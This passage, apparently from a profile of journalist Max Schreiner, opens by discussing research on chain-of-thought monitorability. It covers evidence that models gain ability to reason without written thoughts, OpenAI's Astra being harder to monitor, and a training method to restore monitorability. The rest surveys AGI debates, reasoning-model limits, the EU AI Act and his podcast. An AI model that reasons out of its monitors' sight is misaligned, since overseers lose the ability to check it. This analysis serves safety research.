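This is partly right. Developers choose their architectures, their rewards and whether to train on other models' text, but pretraining is a much harder case. If better text prediction by itself makes models better at silent reasoning, developers can't avoid that effect just by dropping a careless shortcut. They would have to give up some general ability or find something that offsets the loss. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for this link and argued that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without written reasoning. The link is closer to a law of nature than Schreiner's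 phrase suggests, though it isn't one.

The sentence's grammar is odd, because "but also" normally follows "not only". An "only" may have been lost in editing or in translation from German, in which case Schreiner meant that the loss is *not only* a law of nature. This is a guess, but it would explain both the grammar and most of the disagreement with OpenAI's findings.

Tomek Korbak, one of the study's co-authors, who was then at OpenAI, had attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. This doesn't contradict the study, since architecture could matter in general without being the main cause in one model. But it makes "tradeoffs" a weaker explanation for Astra, the example in Schreiner's summary.

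*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) offers the best support for Schreiner's more hopeful reading. It proposed an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The measure is mutual information, I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone reads the reasoning C, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If a safe and an unsafe reply seem equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that shows which reply will follow removes the whole bit, while vague reasoning removes almost none of it.

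The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had been made harder to monitor for the experiment. It also helped monitors predict unsafe replies from models that hadn't been degraded. The result is promising, but a monitor can predict an answer from reasoning that the model didn't use to reach it, and repairing a model altered for an experiment may be easier than offsetting the effects of better pretraining in frontier models.

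For now, developers are accepting at least some of the loss. OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor, but said it wouldn't accept further decline "beyond a limit". Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI didn't explain how it would define that limit.

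## What Schreiner has said about machine thinking, AGI and regulation

According to his profile at The Decoder, the question that keeps driving Schreiner is "whether machines can truly think, or are just getting better at faking it". The profile contains no answer, and a colleague may have written it, since it's in the third person.

In an older version, still online in September 2025, The Decoder described Schreiner as exploring "questions of consciousness and whether machines truly think or just pretend to". The small rewrite changes the question in two ways.

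### Thinking, pretending and faking

The new wording leaves out consciousness, which is a separate problem from thinking, since a machine might solve hard problems without feeling anything. The remaining question is easier to report on because researchers can at least test reasoning with puzzles, while they have no accepted test for feeling. It is unclear whether that was the reason for the change or whether someone just wanted a shorter profile.

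"Pretend" was also an awkward word. Pretending usually requires an intention to mislead, so a machine that really pretended to think would already be doing some thinking. "Faking" can be read more loosely, without implying intention, as in "fake leather". But "getting better at faking it" raises a new difficulty, because people can learn less from watching a better fake.

Functionalist philosophers hold that what makes something a thought is the job it does, whatever the thinker is made of, so they would count a good enough imitation of thought as real thought. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. According to a recent commentary in Nature, language models already qualify as AGI if we judge them by the standard we use for humans. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*,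 Salvaggio (2026) traces this claim to functionalism and replies that it works only "if we squint".

Even for a functionalist, though, whether a model thinks depends on how it produces its answers, not only on how good they are. A machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation would behave perfectly, but nothing inside it would function as a thought.

Others think the inner workings aren't enough for understanding either. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen argues that understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT isn't. People who say it's raining have usually felt rain. Chen's argument is plausible, but people blind from birth can know a great deal about colour, so lacking direct experience doesn't rule out all understanding. Chen could reply that blind people are embedded in the world in many other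 ways. Keyon Vafa, a researcher quoted in the same article, says the field has "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand.

### Chollet's vector programs

A brief in Schreiner's archive, undated but probably from 2023, describes AI researcher François Chollet's account of how language models work. According to The Decoder's summary, a model like GPT-4 stores millions of "vector programs", which it picks up as a by-product of compressing human-generated data. A prompt supplies a "program key", which selects a program, and one or more "program arguments", which the program takes as input.

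In the prompt "Rewrite this as a polite letter: my train was late again," the key is "rewrite this as a polite letter" and the argument is the complaint about the train. The model turns both into vectors (long lists of numbers), and the key determines what the model does to the argument. In symbols, the output is f_k(x), where k is the key, x is the argument and f_k is the program the key selects.

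The model learned the program f_k from many examples of polite and impolite writing, and f_k sits among similar programs. Changing "polite" to "diplomatic" shifts the key a little and selects a neighbouring program, which may do the job better or worse. On this account, prompt engineering is a search for the right key. A computer can also do that search by trying many phrasings on sample tasks and keeping the one that scores best. Chollet therefore expects that prompt engineering will remain critical but that users won't need to do it themselves.

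It's hard to call this faking, because the letter really is polite and the model can write it even if it has never seen that complaint before. The essay *Against LLM Reductionism* warns that calling models "just" massive look-up tables suggests they only memorise and can't handle unfamiliar data, whereas there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms. A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries and doesn't cover 1,000 + 1, while a short addition program handles any pair.

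It's also hard to call it thinking without reservations, because looking up a program and running it doesn't seem to include figuring out what to do when no stored program fits. But people run stored programs too. Most of us would say someone doing long division is thinking, even though they're following a procedure they learned in school. The brief doesn't cover whether a model can combine its programs into a new one when it needs to, which is the more useful question.

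All of this is Chollet's view. The only judgement in the brief not attributed to him is that his view fits recent ideas from labs such as DeepMind, which was exploring automated prompt engineering. Those ideas support his prediction about automation more than the theory behind it, since a lab can automate the search for good prompts without believing in vector programs.

### AGI and the limits of reasoning models

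A search of Schreiner's English author archive turned up no signed commentary on AGI, the limits of reasoning models, extinction risk, AI hype or the EU AI Act, though he may have written some, particularly in German. His clearest signed opinion is still the view, in the 2018 chatbot article, that moral machines need moral developers.

The Decoder, where Schreiner is managing editor, has published a good deal on these subjects, but its articles don't all take the same line, and the opinions in them are not necessarily his. The Decoder's *Deepmind* presents two opinions, neither of them Schreiner's, about Gato, a 2022 model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind declared that "The Game is Over" and that the remaining work was mostly to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient. His colleague Murray Shanahan saw little evidence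 in Gato that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* dismisses the AGI milestone as "mostly smoke and mirrors". OpenAI had described the first AGI as just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, yet its contract with Microsoft made major decisions about money and intellectual property depend on OpenAI "declaring" AGI.

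The strongest reply is that contracts often need a precise threshold even when the change they cover is gradual. People grow up gradually, but the law makes them adults on a particular birthday. The problem with the AGI clause is that, while anyone can check a birthday, OpenAI has billions of dollars at stake in its own declaration. So the writer is right to distrust the process, but wrong if they mean that a gradual view of AGI is incompatible with a contractual threshold.

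The Decoder's most detailed article on the limits of machine thinking, *Apple study finds "a fundamental scaling limitation" in reasoning models' thinking abilities* (June 2025), also lacks Schreiner's byline. It covers an experiment with four kinds of puzzle that researchers made harder step by step. On easy puzzles, ordinary models beat reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought first. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, every model's accuracy fell to zero, and the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more.

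The researchers concluded that these models don't develop general problem-solving strategies. That may be too strong, because a model's accuracy can collapse on longer puzzles even if it is no worse at any single move. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127, ten take 1,023 and twelve take 4,095. If a model got each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrected a mistake, it would solve the seven-disk puzzle about 88% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time.

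This would also explain why the models still failed when the researchers gave them the solution steps, because knowing the method doesn't prevent slips. It doesn't explain the more puzzling result, that the models cut their reasoning short. The researchers cautioned that puzzles cover only a narrow part of real-world reasoning. They also tested models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, so their results are poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

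Near the end, the article describes the models' "so-called thoughts" as "just statistical calculations". The previous sentence mentions researchers who object to treating models like people, so this could be their view or the writer's. Either way, the argument is weak, because brain activity is electrochemical and that doesn't mean people don't think.

### Regulation

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and puts duties on developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Three days later, The Decoder published *The EU's AI Act pushes transparency but could overwhelm developers with paperwork* (2025), in which the AI law expert Joerg Heidrich explores the danger that red tape will overwhelm Europe's technology sector. The byline is "THE DECODER", so these concerns can be attributed to Heidrich but not to Schreiner.

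The best answer to the complaint about paperwork is that outsiders otherwise depend on leaks. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models generally have to document the architecture and the number of parameters, which people were guessing about GPT-4 in 2023. But they give this documentation to regulators on request, and the public gets only a summary of the training data, so European readers would still have had to rely on George Hotz for the number of experts in GPT-4.

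Schreiner comes closer to discussing regulation in the November 2026 item on American training data, which ends by saying that "export controls barely apply" to the sales. It is unclear from that sentence whether he wants tighter controls or is only describing the law.

### The DEEP MINDS podcast

Schreiner has probably said much more about these subjects on the podcast DEEP MINDS. PodcastAI's *DEEP MINDS* describes it as a German-language show on AI and science whose hosts, "Max and Matthias", interview experts. PodcastAI gives no surnames, but Max is very likely Schreiner, who signed the 2025 note to The Decoder's readers as "Max" alongside a Matthias.

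| Episode | Date | Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 November 2022 | Regulating AI | 91 |
| 13 | 13 December 2022 | AI in Germany and Aleph Alpha | 117 |
| 14 | 5 February 2023 | AI in the military | 99 |
| 15 | 14 May 2023 | AI in robotics | 96 |
| 16 | 5 August 2023 | AI at BWI and the German armed forces | 87 |

These five episodes run to more than eight hours. They are a more promising source for Schreiner's opinions than hundreds of briefs, because a host who says "I think" in conversation is plainly speaking for himself. Most of what an interviewer says is weaker evidence of his views. A host who asks whether strict rules would drive start-ups out of Europe may believe it, or may want to hear the guest rebut it. The guests' answers are evidence of a host's views only if that host agrees with them.

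Schreiner's views are hard to infer from the titles. Episode 12 is called "Künstliche Intelligenz regulieren" ("regulating artificial intelligence"). German also uses the infinitive for instructions, so the title could be read as a demand to regulate AI, but it almost certainly just names the topic.

The episode's date matters more, because OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks later and the EU didn't finish the AI Act until 2024. Anything the hosts said in it about regulation was about a draft law and a much less powerful technology, and they could easily have changed their minds since. The episode on Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, came out two weeks after ChatGPT, when it was still unclear how far ahead the American companies would get.

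Two of the five episodes are about the military. Sponsorship may explain this more simply than a particular interest on the hosts' part. BWI, the IT provider of the German armed forces, sponsored episodes of the podcast and was the subject of episode 16. This gave the hosts a financial reason to choose the subject and to go easy on the guest, though it doesn't mean that BWI dictated the questions. Criticism of BWI in that episode would therefore be fairly good evidence of what the hosts thought, unlike praise, which would be weak evidence.

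### What Schreiner chooses to cover

Schreiner's daily news shows little sign of the question that, according to his profile, drives him. In September 2025, he published briefs on a WordPress tool that builds parts of web pages from prompts, an AI system for adjusting television pictures, the chips for a planned AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, and an OpenAI data centre in India. Of fifteen items, comprising these four, three briefs from January 2025 and the eight from November 2026, only the one on monitoring AI reasoning is about how models think. This may be because companies announce products every day, while the philosophy of mind rarely produces news.

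The framing of these items doesn't reveal much about hype either. In his item on Anthropic's stock market listing, Schreiner writes that the company's finances "likely fuel much of the demand" for its shares. That is a reasonable explanation of the demand, given annualised revenue of $81 billion, but it doesn't mean he endorses the target valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly 17 times that revenue. The Decoder's slogan, "AI News Without the Hype", is weak evidence because it is there to sell subscriptions.

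Faking does come up in Schreiner's item on Muse, Meta's calling agent, though sounding human on the phone is a different skill from thinking. Many businesses hang up when they notice that the caller is an AI, but Schreiner writes that synthetic voices keep getting more realistic and harder to detect. Because of the hang-ups, Meta had tested human operators for a while. When Google launched Duplex, people handled one in four of its calls.
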